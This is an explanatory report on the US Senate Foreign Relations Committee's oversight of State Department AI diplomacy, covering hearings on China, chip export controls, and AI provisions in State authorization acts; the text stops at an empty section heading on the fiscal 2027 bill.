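# The US Senate Foreign Relations Committee and International AI Diplomacy

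## The committee's powers and the State Department offices it oversees

The US Senate Committee on Foreign Relations deals with diplomacy. Its 22 members question State Department officials, write the laws that organise the department, vote on the president's choices for ambassador and other senior diplomatic posts, and review treaties before the full Senate votes on them. The committee dates from 1816, according to the encyclopedia entry *United States Senate Committee on Foreign Relations*. The committee took up AI because the State Department represents the United States in international negotiations over the technology, and because senators of both parties see AI as an area of competition with China.

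The committee's formal remit does not mention AI. The U.S. Senate's *Standing Rules of the Senate* assign the committee 19 subjects, including the diplomatic service, the United Nations, treaties, and international scientific affairs where they touch foreign policy. An AI bill goes to the committee only if it falls under one of these. The committee's separate duty to study national security policy, foreign policy and the related parts of international economic policy "on a comprehensive basis" is much wider than its power to legislate. For example, it can hold a hearing on chip sales to China, although a bill to restrict those sales would normally go to another committee.

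### Hearings, laws and nominees

Hearings are the easiest of the committee's powers to use. The rules it adopted in May 2025, printed in the Congressional Record as *U.S. Senate Committee on Foreign Relations Rules of Procedure* (2025), allow a single senator to take testimony. The ranking member, who is the minority party's most senior member on the committee, may call as many witnesses from outside government as the chairman does. Officials usually testify by invitation. If one refuses, the committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to appear or hand over documents, if a majority of its members vote for it. Republicans have held 12 of the 22 seats since January 2025, so Democrats have needed at least two Republican votes to force anyone to testify.

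*Democrats Flip the Senate* (2026), by the law firm Jenner & Block, notes that most House committee chairs can issue subpoenas alone and that every Senate committee may rewrite its subpoena rule when a new Congress begins in January. Even a successful subpoena yields only testimony and documents, so the State Department can answer every question without changing what it does.

The committee drafts State authorization acts, which, once enacted, bind the State Department by law and set its structure, powers and duties. Such an act can create a bureau, require Senate confirmation for the person who runs it, and order the secretary of state to report to Congress by a given date. The full Senate and the House must pass the bill, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. In recent years Congress has passed these acts as part of the annual defense bill, the National Defense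 Authorization Act, to which members attach many other bills because it passes every year.

The committee can send a bill or nomination to the Senate floor only if more than half of its members are physically present, including at least one from each party, and a majority of those present agree. In theory, the minority party could therefore keep a bill or nomination in committee if all its members stayed away.

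Nominees for senior diplomatic posts must pass through the committee before the full Senate decides on them by majority vote. The committee normally waits five business days after a nomination arrives. It may not send the nominee to the full Senate until it has a financial disclosure report and a notarised questionnaire, and executive agencies have granted a security clearance. It can also delay a nominee by not scheduling a vote.

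The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's votes on nominees can split along party lines or be unanimous, as the transcript of its *Business Meeting* (2026) of 29 January shows. The committee approved Frank Weiland, the nominee to run the State Department's anti-narcotics and law enforcement bureau, by 12 votes to 10, with every Republican in favour and every Democrat against. The senior Democrat, Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire, had objected that Weiland gave unresponsive answers and that the bureau cut programmes against crime and drug trafficking while he was its acting head. The committee then approved three career officials together by 22 to 0.

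The committee cannot make a president nominate anybody. At the same meeting, Shaheen complained that the United States was "woefully behind" China in the number of countries where it had diplomats in place, and that the administration was recalling career ambassadors before it had replacements. She had raised this several times with the secretary of state, and in the meeting she could only ask her Republican colleagues to do the same.

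### Treaties and the agreements that avoid a vote

The committee has unusually strong power over treaties because no other committee in either chamber reviews them. When the president submits a treaty, the committee can send it to the full Senate with a favourable recommendation, an unfavourable one or none at all, or it can do nothing. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains that a treaty, unlike a bill, does not lapse when a Congress ends. It stays with the committee until the committee acts or the Senate disposes of it another way, which can take years.

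If the committee reports a treaty, senators may propose changes to the text. They then debate a resolution of ratification, to which they can attach reservations or statements about how the United States interprets particular clauses. The resolution needs the support of two thirds of the senators voting, or 67 votes when all 100 take part. Passing it gives the Senate's "advice and consent", but the president still decides whether to ratify the treaty.

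The two-thirds requirement comes from Article II of the Constitution, and it covers treaties alone. Presidents have two other ways of making a promise to foreign governments:

| Form | Binding under international law? | Senate's part |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Yes | Two thirds of those voting must consent |
| Executive agreement | Yes | No vote on the agreement itself |
| Political commitment | No | No vote |

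According to *Treaties and Executive Agreements*, on the explainer site Legilist, an executive agreement rests on authority the president already has, either from a statute or from the Constitution. If the authority comes from a statute, Congress has in effect agreed in advance, by ordinary majorities. A later president can drop such an agreement more easily than a treaty. A political commitment is weaker still. Governments declare what they intend to do, and a government that breaks its word faces diplomatic consequences but does not violate international law. Because a political commitment creates no legal obligation, it does not need the Senate's consent.

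The best-known international texts on AI are political commitments rather than treaties, such as the code of conduct for AI developers that the Group of Seven (G7) industrial democracies released in October 2023. The Senate's standing rules put executive agreements within the committee's jurisdiction, so it can hold hearings and propose laws on them. But it cannot require a president to turn a pledge into a treaty and submit it to the Senate.

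### Where other committees take over

Other Senate committees handle much of the AI policy that has effects abroad. The Senate's standing rules predate the current interest in AI and don't assign it to any committee, so each AI bill goes to the committee with jurisdiction over its main subject. The rules divide the field roughly as follows.

| AI matter | Senate committee | Subject in the standing rules |
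|---|---|---|
| Limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking machines abroad | Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs | "Export controls" |
| Rules for AI products and companies at home | Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Technology policy; consumer products and services; standards |
| Military use of AI | Armed Services | "Common defense"; "Military research and development" |
| Money for any of these | Appropriations | Spending "for the support of the Government" |
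| Diplomacy about AI | Foreign Relations | "Diplomatic service"; "Treaties and executive agreements" |

Some of the jurisdictions in the table overlap. Banking handles export promotion, and Foreign Relations handles measures "to foster commercial intercourse with foreign nations", so both have some claim to a bill that helps American companies sell AI overseas. Commerce handles technical standards at home, while the State Department argues for American positions on them abroad. The assignment of export controls has the largest consequences for Foreign Relations, because it puts the supply of chips, the strongest American lever over China's AI industry, mainly under another committee.

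The committee also depends on other Senate committees for money and timing. A State Department authorization act can require a new office, but the office's funding comes through the Appropriations Committee. When the act is part of the annual defense bill, its progress depends on that bill, which the Armed Services Committee manages.

### Who has led the committee

Bob Menendez, a New Jersey Democrat, became chairman in February 2021. He focused on China's export of surveillance technology, which his staff had covered in a 2020 report, *The New Big Brother*. He gave up the chair in September 2023 after federal prosecutors charged him with bribery, but kept his seat on the committee.

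Ben Cardin, a Maryland Democrat, succeeded him. Cardin wanted the State Department to lead on global AI governance and to build American policy around privacy, democratic elections and human rights. He warned against leaving AI "to generals without diplomats" when he opened the hearing published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *U.S. Leadership on Artificial Intelligence in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2024).

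James Risch, an Idaho Republican, was ranking member under both men and became chairman on 3 January 2025. His priorities at the same hearing were to set AI standards with allies, keep sensitive technology from China, and train diplomats to use data in their daily work. Cardin joked that their opening statements were so alike that the two might share staff. Both statements covered China and the department's use of data, but Risch gave far more of his time to military and cyber threats.

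Shaheen became ranking member on the same day Risch became chairman. Her technology work on the committee includes a bill on undersea communications cables, written with John Barrasso, a Wyoming Republican. She has also pressed for the United States to match China's diplomatic presence. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whom the committee now oversees, was a member in 2023.

Another change is due in January 2027, because Democrats won nine Republican seats and the Senate majority in the election of 3 November 2026. Shaheen did not run again, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Midterm Elections Augur Oversight Shift* (2026) names Chris Coons of Delaware as the next chairman. He ranks directly after Shaheen among the committee's Democrats, and according to Jenner & Block, seniority has historically counted most when the majority party picks its chairs. Coons is also the leading Democrat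 on the defense subcommittee of Appropriations, one of the committees on which Foreign Relations depends. Risch remains chairman until the new Congress meets.

### The offices at the State Department

Three parts of the State Department have done most of its work on AI. The largest is the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy (here the cyber bureau), which the department opened in April 2022 to bring its scattered work on the internet and digital technology under one head. Congress later wrote the bureau into law, and the department has since divided it. *Cyber Diplomacy* (Love-Grayer, 2025), testimony for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the bureau worked up to spring 2025. An ambassador-at-large, whom the Senate must confirm, led it. Separate units dealt with security in cyberspace, telecommunications networks and internet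 freedom, and another handled planning and foreign aid programmes. The bureau had 108 positions and received about $24 million a year from the department in 2023 and 2024, which is small for a bureau with worldwide duties.

The Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology (the technology envoy's office) followed in January 2023. Its job was to write the department's strategy on AI, quantum computing and biotechnology and coordinate its work on them. It reported directly to the secretary of state, while the cyber bureau reported to the deputy secretary. Officials at the bureau told the auditors that the two overlapped, for instance where AI policy involved wider questions of internet governance. Nathaniel Fick, the first ambassador-at-large, could in practice settle such questions in 2023 because, he told the committee, he oversaw both offices.

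Love-Grayer also reported that the bureau was still struggling to define its role, hire staff and secure the expertise it needed. Roles were blurred partly because the department had chosen to share responsibility for cyber issues, which touch nearly every part of diplomacy. That choice makes it harder for the committee to find out who is responsible for AI.

The chief data and AI officer is responsible for bringing AI into the department's own work. Matthew Graviss had been chief data officer since December 2020 and had recently added the AI title when he testified beside Fick in November 2023. Fick said that his own team dealt with foreign governments and other outside audiences, while Graviss dealt with the use of AI inside the department. Senators would therefore question Fick about Chinese influence at the United Nations and Graviss about whether embassies made good use of their data.

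### What two presidents told the department to do

Presidents can give these offices work without asking the committee. The National Security Memorandum on AI, which the White House (2024) issued under Joe Biden in October 2024, gave the State Department 120 days to write a strategy for promoting international norms on safe and trustworthy AI, covering allies, competitors and bodies such as the United Nations and the G7. It also required the department to report on its work each year to the president rather than to Congress. The strategy was due in February 2025, a month after Biden left office.

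Donald Trump cancelled the memorandum on 5 June 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) called it outdated and a burden on American adoption of AI. The replacement is mainly about defence and intelligence. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) lists the Pentagon, the intelligence leadership and the federal budget and personnel offices, but not the State Department, as recipients of tasks with deadlines.

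Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave diplomats a more commercial role, helping to sell American AI abroad. It also assigned them to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies and bring allies' export controls into line with American ones. About 16 of the plan's more than 100 actions are in its international part, according to Davis Polk's *America's AI Action Plan Pillar 3* (2025). The Commerce Department runs the export programme. The State Department advises on it, and the secretary of state chairs the group that coordinates loans, guarantees and risk insurance for the deals, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*.

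The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* welcomed the aim of countering China in governance bodies but doubted that the department could achieve it. Deep staff cuts threatened parts of the department whose employees knew those bodies and had relationships in them.

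## Hearings on AI and competition with China, 2023 to 2026

The full committee questioned Fick and Graviss about AI on 15 November 2023. The hearing lasted 81 minutes, and the committee's transcript lists 11 of the 21 members as present. International rules for AI were unusually prominent that month. Biden had just signed an executive order on AI, the G7 had released its code of conduct, and Britain had hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States and China endorsed the same declaration.

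### Rules without enforcement

Cardin asked whether the United States meant only to lead by example or would seek "more enforceable ways to establish international guardrails". At the time, American policy rested on promises that leading AI companies had made to the White House. They had agreed to keep their models from producing the most dangerous results, to protect the models against theft and tampering, and to help people recognise AI-generated content. Fick called the promises a first step and defended starting with them, saying they did not slow the companies down and could win international support quickly.

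Cardin said that was fine for allies, but asked what would restrain China, Russia or North Korea. Fick answered that the United States could innovate faster than its rivals, use export controls to keep the most advanced chips from them, and gather a broad coalition behind norms of responsible behaviour, so that Washington would have "the legitimacy and the moral authority" to call out governments that broke them. The first two measures might weaken a rival but would not make it follow a rule, and the norms carried no penalty beyond criticism. Cardin pointed out that Congress had often used sanctions against governments that misbehaved. He said that if the administration did not suggest something comparable for AI, members might have to try on their own.

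Risch wondered whether the whole approach was "barking up the wrong tree" and asked if anyone in the room thought China or Russia would comply voluntarily with norms that did not suit them. Fick pointed out that the volunteers were companies, not governments, but conceded that controlling access to AI software was "somewhere between very difficult and impossible". North Korea had built nuclear weapons while poor, isolated and under sanctions, and sophisticated software was much easier to develop. If Fick was right about software, export controls could work only by restricting hardware, and witnesses at a later hearing made that case in detail.

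Biden was due to meet China's president, Xi Jinping, that day, and press reports suggested that they would pledge to limit the use of AI in nuclear weapons systems. Menendez asked whether an agreement should keep AI out of launch decisions altogether, and how anybody would enforce it. Fick cited a political commitment on military AI that the United States was promoting, and said that lethal systems needed a human "in the loop". He called the question about inspection and enforcement exactly the right one, then referred Menendez to colleagues elsewhere in the department.

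### Europe, standards bodies and the choice of forum

Several senators were as concerned about allies as about China. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, asked about the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk and was then in final negotiations. He feared that companies would have to choose between following European rules and building separate systems without European data.

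Fick said that EU officials had drafted the Act before the release of ChatGPT and that it was already partly out of date. He said the draft would hinder transatlantic police cooperation, for example on facial recognition at borders. Companies had told him that it protected intellectual property too weakly and would deter people from starting AI businesses in Europe. Fick said he had made this case within the previous three weeks to the German minister responsible and to President Emmanuel Macron of France. He told them that continental Europe had already regulated itself out of cloud computing. His evidence was that the five largest cloud companies are American, which is consistent with his explanation but does not prove it.

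He said much less about the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, a formal standing forum for officials from both sides. He mentioned it in one sentence of his opening statement, as one of the mechanisms for developing shared approaches to AI.

Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked how much influence the United States had in the bodies that set international technical standards. He named three that mattered for AI: the International Organization for Standardization, the International Electrotechnical Commission and the UN's International Telecommunication Union. China had been working to increase its presence in them. Fick replied that the United States was "strongly engaged", but gave no figures for American participation and did not compare it with China's. Graviss gave a more specific answer, saying that the bureau that deals with international organisations had its own chief data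 officer, who analysed elections in those organisations to help get Americans onto the committees that write standards.

Van Hollen's questions also showed the department's weak position within the government. The US Trade Representative, who negotiates trade agreements for the president, had recently stopped supporting rules at the World Trade Organization that protected the flow of data across borders. Van Hollen thought this helped authoritarian governments that want data stored where they can spy on it. He asked whether anyone had consulted Fick. "I read about the decision in the press, Senator," Fick answered. Coons later asked in writing whether the agencies had agreed on the decision. Fick restated American support for the trusted flow of data but did not say whether they had.

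Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, asked where the international talks were heading. Fick said the United States could form a new group of democracies with strong technology industries or work through existing alliances and organisations. The department preferred the second option because a new group would need its own secretariat and more meetings. Young observed that the department had not settled on a format or participants. He asked to be told whom it would convene and when, and hoped this would happen in the first half of 2024. Fick described the part companies had played so far but gave no date.

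### What the written answers added

In questions for the record, Cardin asked whether it had been appropriate for China to attend the Bletchley summit, given its use of facial recognition and other AI tools to repress Uyghurs and Tibetans. Fick answered that the British hosts had decided whom to invite. He saw an advantage in China's attendance because China had endorsed a text that explicitly mentioned human rights and transparency, which he thought brought international norms closer to American interests. Risch's objection still applied, because Fick gave no reason to expect China to act on what it had endorsed.

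When asked whether the G7 code would lead to anything more enforceable, Fick said governments should begin with voluntary principles to avoid stifling innovation. He said enforceable rules could come from domestic law, which could then inform international discussions. This would require Congress to act, and Biden wanted it to pass bipartisan AI legislation. Fick also acknowledged that the lack of a comprehensive national data protection law was "a key challenge" when American diplomats asked other countries for commitments on data. He requested more staff and a dedicated foreign aid fund for cyber and digital work.

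Menendez said he would submit a question about people who earn as little as $1 an hour labelling images to train AI systems, and that he wanted "a really responsive answer". Cardin said he would be interested too. The printed record contains questions from Cardin, Coons and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, but none from Menendez and none on that subject.

Graviss's answers dealt mainly with the department's first Enterprise AI Strategy, which Secretary of State Antony Blinken had released the week before the hearing. It had four goals:

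- secure infrastructure
- a workforce ready to use AI
- high-quality data
- responsible innovation

Graviss chaired the Enterprise Data and AI Council, which set the direction for the whole department. Under it was an AI Steering Committee of specialists in fields such as privacy, cybersecurity, law and procurement. The department's Responsible AI Official chaired the steering committee and led on AI risk. Graviss had told Risch at the hearing that her team provided "independent assessments" of AI systems. In his written answers, he added that she reported to him, so the official responsible for spreading AI systems also supervised the person checking them.

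The best-known claim in these answers is that data scientists cut the time needed to produce climate negotiators' briefing materials on 190 countries from 9 hours to 9 seconds. These briefings are fairly standardised, and Graviss did not say how accurate the faster version was or how long people spent checking it. He gave better evidence for a system that sorts old diplomatic cables into those to declassify, those to keep secret and those a person should review. In the department's own tests, the system was more than 97 percent accurate and over 60 percent faster than manual review, including the time for human oversight. Graviss also planned to use generative AI to search the department's more than 60 million cables. He told Shaheen that the passport office, the service her constituents complained about most, was not using AI.

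### Surveillance exports

In 2024 the committee repeatedly discussed China, usually with AI as a side issue. Cardin opened a hearing on 30 July by noting that it was the seventh of that Congress on strategic competition with China. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Strategic Competition with the PRC* (2025), he then admitted that these discussions had not yet produced a law to fund and modernize American diplomacy.

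The subcommittee responsible for East Asia and international cybersecurity held a hearing on digital authoritarianism on 24 September 2024, chaired by Van Hollen. Four senators attended, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Cyberspace Under Threat in the Era of Rising Authoritarianism and Global Competition* (2024). Van Hollen said that China was exporting mass surveillance technology, increasingly enhanced by AI, to governments that used it to monitor and control their populations. He also said that companies in India, Israel and Italy had marketed spyware to oppressive governments, and that some democracies had begun to adopt similar methods.

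Laura Cunningham, president of the Open Technology Fund, cited research that her organisation had supported. It found that more than 110 countries had received "information control technologies" from China or Russia over the previous decade. That category is wider than AI, so the figure reflects the reach of the market rather than the number of governments running AI surveillance. To make repression harder, Cunningham asked for more investment in tools against censorship and surveillance, which would include the work her organisation funds with money from Congress. She also asked for help so that activists in different countries could share warnings as quickly as governments share techniques.

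Mitt Romney of Utah, the subcommittee's senior Republican, doubted that sanctions or appeals for free expression would achieve much. He said authoritarian governments would laugh at being told not to spy on their people. He cited a prediction by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that superintelligence could arrive within a thousand days, and concluded that free countries could protect their rights only by having better technology. Romney's view was close to the first of Fick's three answers from the year before, but he had given up on the third.

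### Chips and the machines that make them

The same subcommittee took up AI again on 2 December 2025, with Ricketts now its chairman and Coons its ranking member. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that Ricketts called it essential to deny China advanced AI chips, and that Coons described chips as America's "sole competitive critical advantage in AI". Coons cited the commerce secretary's estimate that China could make only 200,000 advanced AI chips a year, compared with more than 10 million for the United States and its allies. He and Ricketts planned a bill to write the existing limits on chip sales into law for 30 months.

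All four witnesses came from outside government, so none of them could commit the State Department to anything. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official who worked at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued that controls on chipmaking equipment mattered most. Allen (2025) advised the United States and its allies to stop trying to change China's goal of self-sufficiency and instead make reaching it "as expensive and complicated as possible".

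Allen's main example was SMIC, China's most advanced maker of processors. In April 2018 it reportedly ordered an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on chips. The first Trump administration blocked such sales, and SMIC had been stuck for years at the 7-nanometre generation of chipmaking, well behind the leaders. To show the effect on AI companies, Allen quoted the head of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, who said in 2024 that money had never been the problem, but "bans on shipments of advanced chips" were.

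Allen accepted part of the common objection that controls backfire by pushing China to build its own industry. Controls had made Chinese leaders and companies more determined, though that did not guarantee success, and one memory-chip maker had put more than 800 people, including suppliers' staff, to work on replacing American technology before any significant controls applied to it. But China had also come to dominate solar panels and made rapid progress in electric cars, where the United States applied no export controls, so selling freely would not have kept it dependent. Allen added that these cases do not prove that controls would have stopped China's rise in either industry.

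Tarun Chhabra ran national security policy at Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. His main recommendation was to keep strict controls on AI chips and the tools for making them, which he called the most significant factor the United States could control. He urged the administration not to allow sales of chips close in performance to Nvidia's best, such as the H200. Chhabra (2025) wrote in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's and probably about a hundred times as numerous. He also quoted Xi's admission in April 2025 that China lacked "key core technologies".

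Anthropic had a commercial interest in this advice, since chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors. Chhabra also proposed that Congress and the administration consider an industry-wide restriction on Chinese-owned companies' access to leading AI models. Anthropic had already barred such companies from its own products and lost some sales as a result, and a general rule would make its American rivals lose sales too. These interests don't make his figures wrong, and Allen and Miller, who did not work for AI companies, also thought the American lead in chips was large.

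In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chris Miller (2025) of Tufts University argued that leadership in AI depends on computing power, electricity and talent. He said America led clearly in computing power and trailed in electricity, and that its lead in talent was shrinking. He mainly advised Congress to help American companies attract the world's best researchers. In 2023, by one estimate, 47 percent of leading AI researchers were of Chinese origin, but only 28 percent of leading researchers worked in China, while 42 percent worked in the United States. Since then fewer Chinese researchers had been moving to America, and DeepSeek had built its success on young people who stayed in China during the pandemic. Immigration is outside the committee's jurisdiction, so its members could support Miller's advice but not write it into one of their own bills.

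The last witness, James Mulvenon of Pamir Consulting, focused on the Chinese military. He argued that industry leaders were wrong to claim that the military did not need American chips, because it was already designing them into its systems. Mulvenon (2025) recommended actually enforcing existing controls, working with other democracies and planning industrial policy nationally. He attributed his central claim to "authoritative open sources" but named none in his written statement.

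Mulvenon and Miller disagreed about smuggling. Mulvenon took press reports as a sign that the Chinese military had steady access to large quantities of the most advanced chips. Miller saw no evidence of smuggling large enough to affect the strategic balance, and noted that Chinese companies were reportedly training models in data centres abroad because they could not get enough chips at home. Both could be right if the military needs far fewer chips than China's technology companies do, although Mulvenon described its needs as vast. Better enforcement would matter much more if Mulvenon is right.

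### Rubio before the committee in June 2026

Rubio testified on 2 June 2026 about the State Department's budget for the following year. The war with Iran dominated the session, and AI took up only a few minutes. Ricketts told him that allied governments restricted chipmaking equipment less than the United States did, which let foreign companies sell China equipment that American companies could not. Rubio agreed that the controls were critical, especially for the most advanced equipment. According to Rev's transcript, *State Department Senate Budget Hearing*, he pointed to Pax Silica, a State Department initiative to secure the supply of minerals, chips and other inputs for AI. He thought it had 13 or 14 members, including the United States.

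Ricketts asked whether allies should have to meet the same standard as American companies. "That's our hope," Rubio said, adding that their companies wanted to sell to a large market, as American ones did. Ricketts then mentioned the MATCH Act, his bill to press allies to meet that standard, and asked Rubio to support it. He immediately changed the subject, and Rubio did not say whether he would support the bill.

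Rubio also warned, unprompted, that AI would eliminate some white-collar jobs and that the resulting pressures "could destabilize societies all over the world". He compared the change to industrialisation and suggested that the Senate start thinking about it as a political problem as well as an economic one. Ramirez Uribe (2026) used the warning as the headline of her PBS report, *Rubio says AI advancements could 'destabilize societies all over the world'*. Rubio proposed no policy in response, and Ricketts returned to export controls.

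Democrats attacked the administration over chip sales to China. Van Hollen criticised Trump for lifting restrictions on sophisticated chips, and Senator Brian Schatz asked why the United States would want to sell China "our second best chips", according to his office's *Schatz Presses Secretary Rubio On President Trump’s China Trip*. Six months earlier, the subcommittee's leaders from both parties had argued for keeping such chips out of China, but their agreement had not determined the president's policy.

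Shaheen's more basic complaint was that the department did not answer the committee. She listed requests that had gone unanswered for months, including one that her side had followed up on five times over 435 days. She also said that the administration wanted to cut the department's budget by 44 percent. At the same hearing, Rubio said that America should lead in setting AI standards.

Those standards now had a narrower purpose than in 2023, when Fick had defended China's endorsement of the Bletchley declaration as a gain. In December 2025 Chhabra had proposed voluntary standards that the United States would develop with allies, partly to highlight the risks of Chinese models. Rubio likewise spoke of leading through a group of like-minded countries. The chairmen chose the subjects of these hearings, so the change partly reflects the Republican takeover in 2025, but Coons was as firm about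 chips as Ricketts. Ricketts, who had earlier asked Fick to discourage Europe from adopting strict AI rules, asked Rubio to persuade allies to adopt strict rules on selling machines to China.

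## Laws and confirmation votes

The committee's broadest attempt to legislate on technology and diplomacy was the Strategic Competition Act, which Menendez and Risch wrote together as a response to China. It would have funded partnerships with other countries on digital networks and cybersecurity, pressed for American leadership in the bodies that write technical standards, and authorised $300 million a year to counter Chinese influence. The committee approved it 21 to 1 on 21 April 2021, with Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, voting against.

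Senate leaders then added the bill to a much larger package of research and industrial spending, the US Innovation and Competition Act, which the Senate passed by 68 votes to 32 in June 2021. The House passed a rival package in February 2022, and negotiators could not reconcile the two. Congress kept the parts with the widest support, mainly chip subsidies and science funding, and left out the committee's foreign policy division. Biden signed the resulting CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022.

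The CHIPS Act gave the State Department $500 million over five years for technology diplomacy through the International Technology Security and Innovation Fund. That is $100 million a year, about four times what the cyber bureau received annually from the department. The fund supports secure telecommunications networks and chip supply chains abroad. It also covers other emerging technologies, which could include AI. Each year the president must show Congress how the administration would divide the money among programmes. Congress can change that division in a spending bill, so the Appropriations Committee has more control over the fund than Foreign Relations does.

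### The law on the cyber bureau

Supporters of a permanent cyber bureau wanted a law because secretaries of state had reorganised this work before. Rex Tillerson, Trump's first secretary of state, had closed the office of the State Department's cyber coordinator in 2017. In April 2021 the House voted 355 to 69 for the Cyber Diplomacy Act, which would have created a bureau by statute, but the Senate did not pass it as a separate bill. The department opened its own bureau a year later, and the State authorization act in the December 2022 defense bill gave that bureau a legal basis.

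Under the 2022 law, the head of the bureau has the rank of ambassador and needs Senate confirmation. The head advises the secretary on digital issues and leads the department's diplomacy on cybersecurity, data flows, internet governance and technical standards. The bureau carries out a policy, set out in the U.S. Code, that includes the "development and adoption of internationally recognized technical standards" and the protection of human rights online. In the law, Congress also urges the American ambassador to the United Nations to oppose any measure there that conflicts with this policy.

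The law left the secretary considerable freedom. It initially placed the head of the bureau under the deputy secretary, but the position could be moved under a lower-ranking under secretary if the department consulted the committees and reported to them beforehand. The law also let the secretary assign further duties and set no deadline for filling a vacancy.

### Why the committee uses the defense bill

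A State authorization act has little chance of passing alone. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and the House majority has been too thin to pass much on party lines. The American Foreign Service Association, which represents American diplomats, told its members in August 2026 that changes to the foreign service therefore had to be attached to a "must-pass" bill. The chairs and ranking members of the two chambers' foreign affairs committees must also generally agree on what the act includes. This gives the Senate committee's minority real influence over these acts, which it lacks over subpoenas and nominations.

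The need for agreement also narrows the State Department authorization acts. In September 2025 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced nine bills to reauthorise the department, some meant to write the Trump administration's reorganisation into law. Only three, all bipartisan, reached the final defense bill, alongside provisions from the Senate. The Foreign Service Journal's *FY26 NDAA Includes State Department Authorization Act for Fifth Straight Year* (2026) described the result as "significantly scaled-back" from the House package. The House passed the defense bill by 312 votes to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*, and Trump signed it on 18 December 2025.

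Risch defends annual reauthorisation as a form of oversight. He argued in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Risch on Priorities Included in FY2026 NDAA* that it keeps the department "accountable to taxpayers" and able to adapt.

The act for fiscal year 2024, which became law in December 2023, came closest to what the department had asked for on AI. At the committee's hearing a month earlier, Fick had requested a dedicated foreign aid fund for cyber and digital work. Congress authorised a $150 million fund, according to *Congress Passes State Department Authorization for Third Year in a Row* by fp21, a think tank that studies how to reform American foreign policy institutions.

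The same act created the post of chief AI officer, a title Graviss already held. The officer oversees responsible use of AI in the department and advises the secretary on using AI ethically in diplomacy, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024, Section 6303*, a summary in the AI legislation database AGORA. Another section required officials to consult the chief information officer before approving or rejecting new unclassified software or other information technology that would cost more than $250,000 in a year. This let the chief information officer see most large technology purchases, including AI systems.

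The December 2023 defense bill also included the main laws on AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The committee had approved AUKUS legislation that July. The final law allowed the sale of up to three nuclear-powered submarines to Australia and opened the way to exempting much defense trade with both partners from State Department licenses. The exemption, which required the partners to have export controls comparable to American ones, took effect in September 2024. It matters for AI because the three countries are jointly developing advanced military technology, including AI and autonomous systems. The committee had much more say over AUKUS trade than over commercial chip exports, because the State Department licenses arms sales.

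A year later, a few weeks before Trump returned to office, Congress expanded the cyber bureau's responsibilities again. The next act put the bureau in charge of the Regional Technology Officer Program, according to amendment notes published by Counsel Stack, a legal database. The program posts diplomats abroad to follow technology across several countries.

### AI in the act for fiscal year 2026

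The current act deals with AI mainly as a tool for State Department staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes four sections of the State Department division that cover data, AI and related technology. PolicyRisk's *Strengthening the Chief Information Officer of the Department of State* reproduces legislative notes that include a fifth section, on who supervises the department's technology officials.

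| Section | Subject | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 5174 | The chief information officer and the chief data and AI officer work together and report to the deputy secretary | Recommendation |
| 5301 | A Post Data Program to spread the use of data and AI in embassies | Permission to create it; plan and yearly reports required |
| 5302 | Internal guidelines to track the use of commercial cloud systems abroad | Requirement |
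| 5303 | Detailed reports to Congress on the department's technology projects | Requirement |
| 5304 | Responsible purchase of commercial spyware, and opposition to its misuse | Statement of views and policy |

Much of this came from an amendment that Risch and Shaheen offered in September 2025. The amendment, printed in the Congressional Record as the *Department of State Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, said that the chief data and AI officer "shall report directly" to the deputy secretary for management, or to the other deputy if that post was vacant. The enacted law kept the reporting line but changed "shall" to "should", so the secretary can legally put the officer under someone more junior.

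The Post Data Program changed in the other direction. The amendment covered a "data culture" at embassies and the hiring of data officers. The enacted section, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 5301*, added AI to both and made operational efficiency a goal. It dropped a requirement that each data officer report to the ambassador. The law gave the department until mid-June 2026 to send Congress a plan for hiring these officers and funding the programme, but it does not require the department to create the programme.

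The reports on technology projects could be the most useful part for the committee, because they would help senators judge claims like the one Graviss made about faster briefing materials for climate negotiators. In the September draft, the reports were due every six months for five years and had to name the AI models and suppliers used. The department would measure performance, such as processing times and error rates, before and after each project. If a system's adoption measures were still below 50 percent six months after launch, officials would have to explain how they would raise them.

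The spyware section addresses a problem that Van Hollen's subcommittee examined in 2024. In it, Congress declared that the United States would oppose the use of spyware against journalists and human rights groups. Congress also endorsed responsible purchases of spyware by governments. The September draft named fighting terrorism and drug trafficking as legitimate uses. The section creates no new penalty for a company that sells to an abusive government.

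Neither these sections nor the reporting line sets a goal for negotiations with other governments about AI. The same defense bill gave the Pentagon more substantial instructions. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department must set up a steering committee on its advanced AI strategy and a team to develop standards for testing AI models, and it needs a waiver to use systems from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

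Some provisions outside the technology sections are indirectly relevant to AI diplomacy. The act establishes and expands the Regional China Officer programme, which posts China specialists to embassies. Risch and Shaheen had proposed $5 million a year for it through 2029, partly to place officers at American missions to the United Nations and its affiliated organisations. One of those organisations, the International Telecommunication Union, helps set the technical standards Van Hollen asked about in 2023.

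### The bill for fiscal year 2027

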